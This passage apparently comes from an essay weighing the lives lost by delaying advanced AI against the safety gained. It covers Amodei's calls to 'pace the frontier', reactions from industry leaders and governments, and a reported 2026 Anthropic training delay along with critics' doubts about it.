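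That sentence leaves out the people who would die during the extra year or two. If advanced AI would end all deaths, waiting that long would mean 62 million to 124 million more deaths. The thresholds in Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's model suggest that he was right anyway. If a rescuer who endangers others must save at least three people for each expected death, hurrying by two years is permissible only if it adds at most about 0.52 percentage points to the risk. The low end of Amodei's 2023 estimate of the risk was 10 per cent. If two years of safety work cut that by a tenth, it would remove one percentage point, and the company would have to wait.

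Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, and Elon Musk's whole reply, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, was "Dario is right". Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan in his reply. Governments were less willing. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

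On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had taken further steps on its own, including postponing the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and make its models behave more as it intends. If the delay postponed an end to all deaths by six weeks, about 7.1 million more people would die. But Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing, so the real delay will be shorter, and nobody knows whether this model would have cured anything. Andreessen, who wrote that any slowing of AI leads to deaths, ought to regard the decision as a very serious wrong.

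Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He adds that "we would stop" if Anthropic no longer believed it could be built safely, which is inconsistent with an unconditional duty to build. His position is closer to Pummer's, since he writes that people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it, and that the size of the danger depends on the builders' choices.

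Critics doubt that Amodei has given up much through these choices. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when it had planned to start training. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it released new products in September and November as usual. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead over competitors for the sake of its mission. He and his critics could both be right. A delay that costs the company little is still worthwhile if it makes people safer, and it would confirm that cost is a poor excuse for not waiting.

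A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. If anyone had a duty to save the sick by the fastest route, such a limit would be wrong whenever a system smarter than it allows would find cures sooner. The limit would be reasonable if the companies are free to give up some speed for everyone else's safety, and if less capable systems can do much of the medical work.
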